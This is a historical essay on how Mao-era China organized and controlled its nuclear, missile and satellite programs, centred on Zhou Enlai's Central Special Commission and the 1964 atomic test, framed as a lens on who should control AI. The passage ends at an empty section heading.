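# How Mao's China governed its nuclear and missile programs, and what that implies for control of AI

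## The program, the people and the question about AI

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" (*liangdan yixing*) is the Chinese government's name for the work that gave the country an atomic bomb in 1964, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The word *dan* can mean a bomb or a missile, so the name covers missiles too. China was poor when the work began in 1955, and it lost its only important foreign helper in 1960. It still went from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, a step that took the Soviet Union almost four years and the United States more than seven, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018).

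The case bears on whether China's top leader personally controls a technology that may decide how strong a country is, or whether institutions control it for him.

AI has made the question current. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, has presented the bomb program as a model for technology in general. In April 2018 he recalled that China had "tightened our belts, gritted our teeth" to build the bombs and the satellite, and said that it must now rely on itself again, according to Nicola Leveringhaus of King's College London in Engelsberg Ideas' *How China learned to love the bomb*. At his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and pressed for a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. That July he stressed in Shanghai that AI must always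 remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). That principle does not specify whether the humans in control should be a committee, a ministry, an army command or one man.

### Offices and people

China in these years had a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Communist Party's outranked the state's. The Party chairman headed the Party hierarchy and formally answered to the Central Committee, a large body that seldom met. A smaller Politburo acted for the Central Committee between meetings, and a handful of men on the Politburo's Standing Committee settled most large questions. The Secretariat did this job until the Party revived the Standing Committee in 1956, which is why the decision to build a bomb came from a Secretariat meeting.

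On the state side, the premier headed the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversaw the ministries. The Second Ministry of Machine Building (the Second Ministry) ran the nuclear industry under a deliberately bland name. The Seventh Ministry of Machine Building took over missiles and rockets in 1965. The armed forces answered instead to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Mao chaired. A separate military body, the Defense Science and Technology Commission, oversaw weapons research.

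The Party could give orders to any ministry. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) prints a July 1961 order in which the Central Committee told the Coal Ministry to give the Second Ministry an experienced shaft-sinking team and told the Health Ministry to find a Beijing hospital for the Second Ministry's patients. The order also gave all of the Second Ministry's freight the status of military transport.

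Six men come up again and again:

- Mao Zedong chaired the Party, and the Central Military Commission with it, until he died in September 1976.
- Zhou Enlai was premier from 1949 until his death in January 1976, and from November 1962 he also headed the Central Special Commission, a high-level body for directing the nuclear program.
- Nie Rongzhen, a marshal, led the Defense Science and Technology Commission and had earlier negotiated the largest Soviet aid agreement.
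- Zhang Aiping, a general and one of Nie's deputies, was in charge at the site of the first atomic test and later became defense minister.
- Lin Biao, also a marshal, became defense minister in 1959 and then Mao's chosen successor, and died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.
- Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist from MIT and Caltech, returned from the United States in 1955 and took charge of China's missile academy.

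### The chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1955 | An enlarged Secretariat meeting approves a nuclear weapons program |
| 8 October 1956 | Qian Xuesen becomes director of the new missile academy |
| 15 October 1957 | The Soviet Union promises a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints |
| 20 June 1959 | Soviet leaders approve a letter withholding the model |
| 23 August 1960 | The last Soviet nuclear specialists have gone home by this date |
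| November 1962 | Party leaders create the Central Special Commission |
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic test, a 22-kiloton uranium device on a tower at Lop Nur in Xinjiang |
| 27 October 1966 | A Dongfeng-2 missile delivers a live nuclear warhead |
| 17 June 1967 | First hydrogen bomb, with a force of 3.3 megatons |
| 24 April 1970 | First satellite, Dong Fang Hong I |

Good sources get some of these dates wrong. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the missile test to 25 October 1966 rather than the usual 27 October. Shen and Xia date the first atomic test to 23 October in one passage, though they give the correct date elsewhere.

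Two of Mao's political campaigns interfered with this timetable. The Great Leap Forward, which he launched in 1958, forced peasants into collective farms and tried to meet industrial targets by mass effort. Speaking to the Central Military Commission that June, Mao promised 60 million tons of steel a year within five years, and atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles within ten. China built both kinds of bomb on time but missed the steel target, and the farm policy caused a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. Work at Plant 221, the weapons research base in Qinghai province, slowed to a crawl.

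The Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and ended only with Mao's death. Mao called on students and workers to attack officials and intellectuals he suspected of betraying the revolution. Young Red Guards beat and humiliated their teachers, rival factions fought inside factories and ministries, and much of the senior leadership lost power, including the head of state, Liu Shaoqi. The persecution reached scientists building the weapons. Yet the missile test, the hydrogen bomb and the satellite launch all came in the campaign's first four years, and any account of who controlled the program has to explain how that was possible.

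### Soviet aid and its end

China began its nuclear program with Soviet help. Mao's interest in the bomb predated the program. By Shen and Xia's account, the Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists with knowledge of rockets and nuclear energy in 1946, the same year Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger. American nuclear threats during the fighting over Taiwan in 1954–55 probably explain when China decided to build a bomb better than they explain why Mao wanted one. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev, surprised by the request, told Mao that China would do better to spend its money on its economy and rely on Soviet weapons for protection. He offered a small research reactor, which Mao accepted as a step toward a bomb.

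Three months later, the Secretariat heard reports from the minister of geology, his deputy and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Mao then told the meeting that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could also succeed without it.

Khrushchev changed his mind about helping China with weapons in 1957. That June a group of his colleagues tried to remove him, and he needed the backing of other communist parties, especially China's. Mao gave it promptly. In October the two governments signed an agreement for Moscow to supply the teaching model, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help with designing a test site. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev personally decided to give this aid in return for Mao's support. They have no document in which he says so, but the timing supports their view, since Moscow had been putting off Chinese requests for months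 before the crisis and answered the next one within weeks.

The first R-2 missiles, an improved Soviet version of the German V-2, reached the Chinese border by train in December 1957, and 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to handle them by July 1958. A former vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the Second Ministry alone, while Russian sources put the number for the nuclear program at 640.

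Moscow also limited what its experts could share. Each Soviet bomb specialist could lecture only on the part of the 1951 design he had been responsible for, although a better design existed. A missile general, Aleksandr Savel'ev, had orders to discuss only the equipment that China already had.

Soviet aid broke down after the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow. China then obtained an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. Beijing put off Soviet requests for it, and when the missile reached Moscow, a crucial part of its homing system was missing. Khrushchev, already afraid that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States, held back the teaching model. According to a Russian oral history that Shen and Xia cite, the model had been sitting under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year. In the letter of June 1959,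 the Soviet leaders cited the test-ban talks in Geneva instead and spoke of reconsidering in two years. But the Soviet specialists left in the summer of 1960 and took important blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to help with, nine were complete that September and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment.

Chinese officials code-named their first bomb 596, for June 1959. In a talk that Shen and Xia reproduce, Mao told a Party conference in July 1960 that advanced technology from Khrushchev would have been "a difficult debt to repay".

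Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet aid, and that the withdrawal of that aid slowed the program without stopping it. That seems right. The enrichment plant, the trained physicists and the missile units all had Soviet beginnings, but the Chinese still had to solve many design and production problems alone. The break also simplified the politics by leaving the decisions to people in China. Until 1960, one foreign leader had been able to speed the program up or slow it down as his own position required, and he had done both.

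### What "control" can mean

"Control" of the program can mean three different powers. The first is deciding goals, such as whether to build a bomb, how much to spend on it during a famine, and when to test it. The second is managing the work, which means finding the engineers, uranium and railway wagons, and settling technical disputes. The third is commanding the finished weapons. Command can itself be divided, because a unit may have custody of a warhead, meaning physical possession, without the authority to use it.

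Different people can hold these powers. Zhou Enlai described one division in May 1965, a week after China's second atomic test. He told a group of senior officers that Mao had decided there would be an explosion, but that the power to set the day had gone to the Central Special Commission and the people at the test site, with Zhou and the army's chief of staff consulting in the rear. This division doesn't show who could have ordered a nuclear strike in a war. Proof that Mao ordered the bomb would therefore show who set the program's goal, but not who managed the program or had command of the weapons.

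A leader has the final say when he can settle a question against the wishes of every other office-holder. He may rarely use that power, and he may hold it over goals while knowing very little about how the work is going.

The same divisions apply to AI. Someone must decide how much of a country's money and electricity to commit to it, someone must manage the chips, laboratories and model training, and someone must be able to direct a finished system or switch it off. Even with a strong answer about who does one of these jobs, we would know little about who does the others.

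### How far to trust the record

Much of what we know about the program comes from people with a stake in its reputation, as the footnotes in Shen and Xia show. Mao's words at the January 1955 meeting come from an official history of the nuclear industry published in 1987. Its chief editor, Li Jue, was a general who had run the weapons base. Much of the account of the missile negotiations relies on Nie Rongzhen's memoirs, his biography and a published chronology of his life.

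The original documents also need to be read with care. Most of Zhou's letters and reports on the program in Shen and Xia's translation appeared in 1994 in a Party history journal, whose editors chose what to print. Nie's July 1960 report to Mao on the Soviet break is available there only in abbreviated form. Nobody outside the Party's archives can tell whether the missing letters would show Mao interfering more than the printed ones do, or less.

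Shen and Xia also use Russian records, papers from China's Foreign Ministry and a provincial archive, and interviews with people who took part. These sources let them test claims such as Khrushchev's. He told Japanese visitors in 1964 that Moscow had kept no secrets from the Chinese, while Nie complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, but the surviving instructions to Soviet specialists fit Nie's account better.

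The likely direction of the sources' bias matters most for the question of control. The main Chinese histories and memoirs appeared after 1976, when the Party wanted to honor Zhou and Nie, preserve Mao's standing as founder, and blame Lin Biao and the radicals of the Cultural Revolution for the damage. Stories of Mao's foresight or Zhou's rescues suited those aims, so they deserve some suspicion. A working letter about the weather at a test site is less suspect because its author was writing to get an answer from a colleague, not for posterity.

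The program became known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite" only later. In the 1950s, officials spoke of "sophisticated weapons" or "new national defense technology". The Party, the State Council and the Central Military Commission created the Two Bombs, One Satellite medal in 1999, under Jiang Zemin, and books, a research association and a museum followed. The single name makes the nuclear industry, the missile academy and the satellite effort look more like one plan under one authority than they were.

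Leveringhaus argues in Engelsberg Ideas that the Party decides who and what in its nuclear past is worth remembering, and when. Yu Min, the physicist whom Chinese accounts call the father of the hydrogen bomb, stayed anonymous for about thirty years, until 1998. The Party celebrates a story of national self-reliance under its guidance, so it leaves out the Soviet specialists and the harm to people and the environment. The medals went to 23 scientists and engineers, but not to Zhou, Nie or Zhang Aiping, so the list is a poor guide to who gave the orders.

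## The Central Special Commission and how it ran the work

Zhou Enlai's Central Special Commission was a committee of fifteen senior officials. It had no factories, laboratories or troops of its own, but its members could supply them because most ran or helped run a ministry, planning agency or part of the armed forces that the bomb depended on. Zhou called it the "15-member special commission" in a letter to Mao, and Chinese writers still shorten its name to *zhuanweihui*, "the special commission".

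Several bodies with similar names shared the same men, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Body | Head in 1962 | Answered to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Ministry | Liu Jie | State Council | Ran the uranium mines and plants and designed the bomb |
| Defense Science and Technology Commission | Nie Rongzhen | Central Military Commission | Planned and supervised weapons research |
| Central Military Commission | Mao Zedong | Party leadership | Commanded the armed forces |
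| Central Special Commission | Zhou Enlai | Party leadership | Made ministries, researchers and the military work to one plan for the bomb |

Documents from August 1964 also mention a separate "special committee". Li, Bo and Luo (1964), in *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself*, proposed thirteen members for a committee inside the State Council that would prepare the economy for a surprise attack. They included themselves and Li Xiannian, and all four men already sat on Zhou's commission. A reference to a "special committee" in 1964 therefore may not concern the bomb.

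### Whether to stop during the famine

Party leaders had promised the bomb priority long before they created the commission. Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, called for concentrating "human, material, and financial resources" on nuclear weapons and put other construction projects second. A year later, after Moscow had withheld the teaching model, Zhou passed on a decision to start from scratch and allow eight years for the bomb, according to Chen's *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (2025).

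The famine put that priority in doubt. Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, describe a heated argument at a defense industry conference in the summer of 1961 in Beidaihe, the seaside resort where Party leaders met. Officials from the defense industries wanted to suspend nuclear weapons and work on conventional arms. Leaders responsible for the economy wanted to wait until it had recovered a little. Officials in charge of weapons research replied that nothing hurts research more than giving up halfway. Nie Rongzhen stressed the bomb's strategic importance. After hearing the reports, Zhou sided with Nie and the research officials, arguing that China could keep an enemy from using missiles and nuclear weapons only by having its own.

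Li Xuge, who later assisted Zhang Aiping during the first test, warned against treating the losing side as foolish. He recalled that the Great Leap Forward had badly damaged production and that problems had piled up everywhere, so the economic leaders had good reason to want a delay. His testimony carries some weight because he was on the winning side.

The dispute seems to have been about how much damage a pause would do. If the Second Ministry could stop for three years and resume where it had left off, the economic leaders had the better case, since food and steel were more urgent than a bomb. If its teams would scatter and its half-built plants decay, a pause might amount to cancellation. Neither side could prove its point in 1961, but the Soviet withdrawal had shown how damaging an interruption could be, which probably helped the researchers.

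The argument over whether to continue the weapons programs went on even after the Central Committee decided on 16 July 1961 to strengthen the nuclear industry. On 20 August, Nie sent Mao a report urging that work on atomic bombs and missiles continue. Jiao and Sun write that Mao, Zhou and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, strongly supported him. In early October, Zhang Aiping inspected the plants and the bomb designers' work. He reported on 14 November that China might be able to make a nuclear weapon in 1964 if the basic conditions for research were in place, and he listed the problems that needed urgent attention. His inspection changed the question from whether China should continue to what the program lacked, which officials could work through more easily than a dispute about national priorities.

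The cost of the bomb remained controversial outside the government. In Hong Kong, the novelist and newspaper owner Louis Cha argued that China should put its economy first, while Chen Yi declared that the Chinese could do without trousers but not without the bomb. Jiao and Sun take the successful test of 1964 as a sign that China's leaders had more foresight than Cha. Although the test proved that China could build a bomb during hard times, it could not show whether the money would have done more good in farming.

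### Scattered people and materials

Even after the argument was won, the Second Ministry lacked much of what it needed. In July 1961 the Central Committee issued an order to fill the gaps, which the Wilson Center has published in full as *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision with respect to Several Issues* (1961). The order gave the ministry 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, and 78 lower-ranking officials, all due before October. It also took a technical school from each of two other ministries, about twenty medical researchers and thirty senior doctors from the Health Ministry, and a sanatorium from the trade unions.

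The Party sent this order to ten addressees, some of them whole groups of ministries or regional offices, and asked them to "study and seriously implement" it. The order left some decisions open. The State Planning Commission and the First Ministry of Machine Building, which made civilian machinery, still had to agree on which instrument factories the Second Ministry would receive. The Education Ministry still had to choose the university departments that would train nuclear specialists. The Party's Organization Department was clearly responsible for transferring officials, but for most other items nobody had an obvious way to make a reluctant ministry comply.

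Scientists were spread just as widely. The Great Leap Forward had encouraged everyone to take part in atomic science, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened branch nuclear institutes in cities such as Xi'an, Wuhan and Guangzhou. According to Chen, officials merged many of these groups into a few institutes in 1961 and 1962. But the bomb still needed uranium chemists, metallurgists, mathematicians and explosives experts who worked for different employers. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, counts five "armies" of researchers: the industrial ministries, the Academy, the universities, the defense research institutes and local organizations.

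China already had committees to coordinate the organizations involved. In July 1955 the Party put three leaders, Chen Yun, Nie Rongzhen and Bo Yibo, in charge of nuclear affairs. In 1958 the Academy created a nuclear science committee of 25 members, mostly scientists and university heads, who could divide up research and publish translations of foreign work. A group for new materials followed in December 1959. In 1961 Nie demanded that the Academy, the Second Ministry and the missile academy twist themselves "into one rope". That July the Defense Science and Technology Commission proposed two joint groups to connect the Academy with the other two.

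According to Chen, China created another committee because it had no high-level body to give administrative orders and move resources between these organizations. The July 1961 order supports this. A committee of scientists could agree that a plant needed better instruments, but it couldn't take a factory away from the First Ministry.

### From a two-year plan to a commission

According to Chen, the nuclear program completed its tasks under the second five-year plan in 1962, despite the Soviet withdrawal and the famine. The Second Ministry then sent the Party leadership a "two-year plan" for a first atomic test in 1964. Leaders could then judge every other ministry's contribution against that date.

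Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, also ran the office that coordinated the defense industries. In a report to Mao, he backed the plan and proposed a special commission to carry it out. Chinese Party histories usually date the report to 30 October 1962 and Mao's written approval to 3 November. Mao told officials to cooperate vigorously and do the work well. In the longer version of his note in these histories, he first wrote "very good" and told them to proceed as proposed. Chen describes Mao's note as a response to the two-year plan rather than to Luo's report, a small difference because the report supported that plan.

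Zhou could show Mao's note to a minister who was slow to help, though it set no budget, named no members and gave no instructions about the bomb itself. Its phrase about vigorous cooperation (*dali xietong*) was still in official use in 1999, when Jiang Zemin included it in his definition of the "spirit" of Two Bombs, One Satellite.

Chen places the Politburo's decision to create the commission right after Mao's approval. Its first meeting is usually dated to 17 November 1962. At the second, on 29 November, Zhou's commission ruled that advanced defense technology should "first grasp the atomic bomb". Exactly a year earlier, by Jiao and Sun's dates, the Defense Science and Technology Commission had sent the Party a draft seven-year plan that centered on the bomb and missiles and put missiles first. At least on paper, Zhou's commission changed the order of priorities that the military's research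 planners had proposed.

### Fifteen members and what they could supply

Chen lists the members as one premier, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. Their main posts at the time show why the Party chose them.

| Member | Main post |
|---|---|
| Zhou Enlai | Premier, chairman of the commission |
| He Long | Vice-premier; a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission |
| Nie Rongzhen | Vice-premier; head of the Defense Science and Technology Commission |
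| Luo Ruiqing | Vice-premier; army chief of staff |
| Li Fuchun | Vice-premier; head of the State Planning Commission |
| Li Xiannian | Vice-premier; finance minister |
| Bo Yibo | Vice-premier; head of the State Economic Commission |
| Lu Dingyi | Vice-premier; head of the Party's propaganda department |
| Zhao Erlu | Deputy head of the Defense Industry Office |
| Zhang Aiping | Deputy chief of staff |
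| Liu Jie | Minister, Second Ministry |
| Wang Heshou | Minister of metallurgy |
| Gao Yang | Minister of chemical industry |
| Duan Junyi | Minister, First Ministry of Machine Building |
| Sun Zhiyuan | Minister, Third Ministry of Machine Building (arms and aircraft) |

Chen's phrase "seven ministers" seems slightly imprecise, since the table shows that Zhang Aiping held a military post. The table also suggests that the leaders thought the bomb was being held up by industrial supply and coordination more than by physics. It lists no physicists, but it includes three men who controlled the national plan, the budget and the running of industry, and four ministers whose factories made metals, chemicals and machinery. Physicists advised the leadership through other routes, including the Academy's nuclear science committee, which Chen calls the highest group of expert advisers under the commission.

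Lin Biao was not a member either, although he was defense minister and ran the daily business of the Central Military Commission for Mao. The military was still well represented, because He Long and Nie sat on both commissions.

### How the commission gave orders

According to Chen, the commission had four tasks. It had to direct the nuclear industry and weapons research and testing so that the test would take place sooner, and get the different organizations to work together. It also had to check that the industry drew up and followed its development plans, and move people, materials and money as the work required.

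In effect, this last task let the commission requisition supplies. Before November 1962, if the Second Ministry needed a special alloy that the Metallurgy Ministry was slow to make, it could ask its rival for help or seek an order from the Party. Afterwards, both ministers sat on the commission with the heads of planning and finance, and the premier chaired it. A minister could still object, but he had to do so in front of the people who controlled his own ministry's supplies.

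A small staff office followed up on decisions between meetings. It sat inside the Defense Industry Office, and Zhao Erlu ran it, according to the usual Chinese accounts. This kept the commission small, but it also meant Zhou relied on civil servants and officers who had other superiors. Chen concedes that the commission was organizationally "thin" compared with a research institute, which had its own buildings and staff.

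Zhou gave orders to the ministries and to the commanders he appointed. They reported back to him, and he decided what to settle himself and what to send up to Mao and the other leaders. The commission was supposed to manage work toward goals that the Party leadership had chosen, but its choices about which work to do first came close to setting goals. After the first atomic test, for example, the commission decided to speed up work on a reactor for nuclear submarines, and researchers had to work on that project as well as the hydrogen bomb.

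### The October 1964 test from start to finish

The first test is the best example of how this worked, because several of Zhou's letters from those weeks have been published. The fullest outline is ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from *Active Defense* (2019) by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel.

In April 1964 the commission set up a command department for the test and put Zhang Aiping in charge. As a deputy chief of staff, Zhang had superiors in the military, but for this job he reported directly to Zhou. In August he and Liu Xiyao, a vice-minister of the Second Ministry, supervised a rehearsal with all the components they would use in the real test. Zhou told Zhang to report the results to him personally over a special telephone line from the test site to his office, which bypassed any ministry or headquarters that might have softened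 bad news.

The rehearsal succeeded, and Zhou called the commission's ninth meeting for 16 and 17 September to discuss the test date. Fravel describes the commission as split between members who wanted to test in October and members who preferred the spring of 1965.

The commission did not settle the question. On the evening of 21 September Zhou asked Mao for a decision and set out three options, as Zhou's *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964) shows:

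- China could test that year, preferably between mid-October and early November, after at least twenty days of preparation.
- It could wait until April or May 1965 and test the device in quick succession with a bomb dropped from an aircraft. The site would then need to prepare for winter in October.
- It could delay further for strategic reasons and time the test to fit the construction of a second set of bases and the production of missiles and warheads.

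Fravel's two camps correspond to Zhou's first two options. The third option, a delay, raised a larger issue than weather or engineering, which was whether China should reveal its bomb before it had a reliable way to deliver one. Zhou wrote that a delay of this kind would need a policy decision, and he recommended none of the three options.

Zhou did press for speed. He wanted an answer by 24 September, which fits his estimate that preparation would take twenty days and so end on 14 October. He told Mao that Luo Ruiqing was about to leave on a tour but could delay it by a day for a meeting, and he asked Mao to invite He Long, Chen Yi and Peng Zhen, the Party boss of Beijing. Although Zhou chaired a commission of vice-premiers and ministers, he had to schedule this national decision around Mao.

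Fravel writes that Zhou reported the options to Liu Shaoqi and Mao for the final decision. Mao chose the earlier date, saying "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." According to Fravel, leaders then moved the test from early to mid-October to avoid the visit of foreign dignitaries for the national day on 1 October. This can be only part of the reason, because Zhou's letter of 21 September had already given mid-October as the start of the best period, and with twenty days of preparation still to do, early October was no longer possible.

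Zhou kept the test date from nearly everyone. Fravel reports that he restricted it to the Politburo Standing Committee, the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission and Peng Zhen, "a total of eight people". But the Standing Committee alone had seven members in 1964, so these groups add up to ten. Zhou's next letter is a better guide to who knew. He addressed it to eight men: Mao, Liu Shaoqi, Lin Biao, Deng Xiaoping, Peng Zhen, He Long, Nie Rongzhen and Luo Ruiqing. The list omits Zhu De and Chen Yun, who sat on the Standing Committee, and includes Luo, who belonged to none of Fravel's categories. The people preparing the test also had to know the date, so the limit can only have applied to the leadership. It excluded most of the ministers who had debated the date in September.

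Zhou also set code words for the test. The bomb was "Miss Qiu", the tower was her "dressing table" and the detonator was her "braid". Zhang sent his assistant Li Xuge to deliver the most sensitive messages in person rather than use the telephone.

He had to do so in October, when a new weather forecast threatened the schedule. On 10 October Zhang and Liu Xiyao wrote a report proposing to wait for good weather between the 15th and the 20th, and Li flew to Beijing with it. Zhou agreed and forwarded the report to the eight leaders at 1:30 a.m. on 11 October. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), he explained that he planned to telephone Zhang in code and tell him that "we agree with all the arrangements". Zhang's team would then choose the day and time based on the weather at the site and inform Beijing. Fravel writes that all eight leaders approved the change.

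The commanders at the site, not Mao or Zhou, picked the day from the six-day window. Mao had chosen autumn over spring. Zhang had proposed the window, and Zhou had accepted it and cleared it with the other leaders. Each decision went to someone who had the relevant knowledge, and Zhou made sure that nobody senior could later complain of being left out.

In the same letter Zhou divided up the remaining tasks. Luo would have the General Staff organize air defense. Liu Jie would handle secrecy and the moving of documents, equipment and instruments. Zhou took on the announcement himself. Between 11 and 14 October he gathered officials from the Foreign Ministry, the commission and the General Staff, supervised the drafting of the government statement with the editor of the *People's Daily* and two other officials, and sent it to Mao and five other leaders for approval.

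The bomb exploded at three in the afternoon on 16 October, the second day of the window, and Zhang called Zhou on the direct line to report the result.

Zhou followed a similar procedure seven months later for the first bomb dropped from an aircraft. The crews had planned to drop it on the morning of 8 May 1965, but the high-altitude winds shifted toward the northeast and the commanders immediately halted the test. The weather improved after two days, and Zhou consulted Luo Ruiqing and other officers about a new window on 12 and 13 May before writing to Mao in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Test* (1965). This matches what Zhou told senior officers later that month about leaving the date to the commission and the people at the site. It also suggests that the October arrangement was a regular practice rather than a one-time favor to Zhang.

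### The commission takes on missiles

The first device China tested was mounted on a tower and was not yet a weapon. Fravel writes in ThePrint that soon after the test, Zhou told Zhang Aiping and Liu Xiyao that "the center" had scheduled an air-dropped bomb for 1965, a missile with a nuclear warhead for 1966 and a hydrogen bomb for 1967. China met all three dates. "The center" is the usual Party term for its top leadership, so it is unclear from the phrase whether Mao, the Standing Committee or Zhou himself set the schedule.

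The October 1966 missile test required fitting the Second Ministry's warhead to a rocket from a different organization. Chinese sources usually date the Party's decision to extend the commission's remit to missiles to March 1965, and new members joined from the missile and electronics industries. Zhou's commission coordinated the industries, while Nie Rongzhen, the head of the Defense Science and Technology Commission, commanded the test. Jiang (2025), in *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons*, writes that Qian was the technical leader, organized the development of the improved Dongfeng-2A missile, and helped Nie direct the flight.

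Chen writes that after the hydrogen bomb, Zhou delegated approval of nuclear work to the Second Ministry, gave the Defense Science and Technology Commission and the Defense Industry Office responsibility for parts of it, and turned his own commission toward strategic missiles and satellites. Chen's source is a collection of stories about Zhou from a Party publishing house, so these details are less certain than those in his letters. If the account is right, the commission's direct control over nuclear work was temporary, and Zhou loosened it once the work became routine.

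### How much credit the commission deserves

Chinese historians tend to rate the commission highly. Chen credits it with directly advancing the bomb's development and treats it as an example of concentrating resources on a great task. Jiang, writing on the five research "armies", calls the whole effort a scientific "war of annihilation" that other countries could learn from.

The best evidence for this view is the timing. The Second Ministry promised a test for 1964, the commission took charge of the plan, and the test took place that year, about three years ahead of the eight-year target Zhou had announced in 1959. The cooperation was also extensive. More than 30 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took on over 300 research projects for the nuclear program, and the Institute of Atomic Energy sent 914 scientists and technicians to other organizations between 1959 and July 1965.

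These figures are weaker evidence of the commission's effect than they seem. Many of the 914 had probably moved before it existed, since the count starts three years earlier. In May 1961 the Second Ministry had already proposed a test in 1964, and that November Zhang Aiping had judged the date possible. By late 1962 the program had survived the argument over whether to stop it and had met its research targets. The commission therefore took over a project that was already recovering, and we can't know how much time it saved.

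These writers have a reason to present the commission as a method that China can use again, though this doesn't make their dates wrong. Chen, Jiao and Sun work at the Academy's institute for the history of science, Jiang works at a nuclear plant, and all four published in the same 2025 supplement of the Academy's journal. Chen ends by recommending that China continue Xi Jinping's new whole-nation system, his policy of concentrating state and market resources on chosen technologies.

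The word "efficient" also needs qualifying, because the program was fast as a result of taking people and materials from other work. Chen notes that work on nuclear power stations, medicine and farming stalled or shrank as soon as the weapons took priority. During the famine the Institute of Atomic Energy cut nearly 2,000 staff, most of whom went to new units of the nuclear industry. The Chinese accounts do not add up the losses to other work.

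Skeptics of the commission argue that it failed to prevent conflict among the organizations that built the weapons because it had little advantage over the Central Military Commission. Both were central Party bodies, but the military one was older and permanent, had its own chain of command and was chaired by Mao. Zhou could overrule a minister of metallurgy without much trouble, but if senior officers resisted him, he had no higher rank to invoke and would have had to take the matter to Mao.

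The makeup of the two bodies fits this argument. Zhou relied for research and testing on the Defense Science and Technology Commission, which was part of the military hierarchy, while his own staff office belonged to another organization. When he changed the date of the first test, he cleared it with Lin Biao, He Long and Nie Rongzhen, the three vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. This may have been courtesy, but he would have had less need to do it if he could command the military himself. The Central Special Commission also had no real resource except its members, so it would lose its hold on a ministry if that minister fell from power, as several did in the Cultural Revolution.

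The test itself supports the skeptics' case less. The commission split over the date in September 1964 and referred the choice to its superiors. That is weak evidence that it couldn't resolve conflicts, because the options included delaying China's entry into the nuclear club for strategic reasons, and any government would have left that decision to its top leaders. The letters that the Party journal printed show the military, the Second Ministry and the Foreign Ministry all doing what Zhou asked once Mao had chosen, with no sign of obstruction.

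Praise and criticism of the commission mostly concern different periods. From 1962 to 1965, the country's leaders agreed on the goal, Mao had approved it in writing, and the ministries mainly needed someone to decide what each would give up. The commission, made up of the ministries' own chiefs and led by the premier, suited that job very well. It had no comparable way to settle power struggles among those chiefs or between them and the military, and only Mao could have provided one.

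## What Mao decided and what he delegated

Mao had the final say in disputes among his senior officials, but he ran very little of the weapons program from day to day. In July 1957, for example, an official wrote to Zhou Enlai that the plan for the atomic industry was unfinished and that a technical agreement with Moscow would have to wait. Zhou more or less made the decision himself. The copy from the Wilson Center (1957) includes his instruction to send the letter promptly to Mao, Liu Shaoqi, Deng Xiaoping and the defense minister, Peng Dehuai. Zhou added that he proposed to agree and let the Foreign Ministry handle it.

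A leader who delegates work like this gives up some power only if rules or rivals protect the deputy, so that the leader can't simply take the job back. If the deputy keeps the job only while the leader is content, the leader has delegated the work but kept the power. The paperwork looks the same in both cases as long as the two agree. Judging Mao's interventions in the program therefore requires knowing who advised him and whether anyone could have refused, as well as what he decided.

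### January 1955: the decision to build

By the time the Secretariat met on 15 January 1955, Mao had already asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons. This left the geologists and the physicist Qian Sanqiang only to advise him on whether a program was possible. They had evidence that it was, because prospectors had found uranium in the southwest. China Brief's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements* describes Mao as excited by the sample they brought. Mao chaired the meeting himself and gave the order to go ahead, according to Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*.

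Formally, the other leaders at the meeting could have refused. None of them is known to have objected, though an official history would be unlikely to record an objection. They probably had little wish to object, since TDHJ writes that most of the top leadership shared Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb. The meeting therefore shows that Mao made the decision, but not whether his colleagues could have stopped him.

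Most scientists had no chance to object. In January 1956, Zhu Kezhen, a meteorologist and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in his diary that he hadn't expected the government to attach so much importance to science. Zhu was not a Party member, and the historian Zuoyue Wang thinks he probably still didn't know about the decision a year after Mao made it (*The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, 2015).

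Within about two weeks of Mao's decision to build a bomb, Zhou had started looking for staff. In *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (Zhou, 1955), he complained to the State Council that the government had long failed to transfer a physicist from Zhejiang University because the man was a deputy dean. Zhou said it would now order the transfer, and a university that couldn't find a new dean could keep the old one in an honorary capacity. He also wanted the drilling crews of three ministries, about 80,000 people, to learn to recognize uranium ore and keep any discoveries secret.

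### 1956: the army's budget and the scientists' plan

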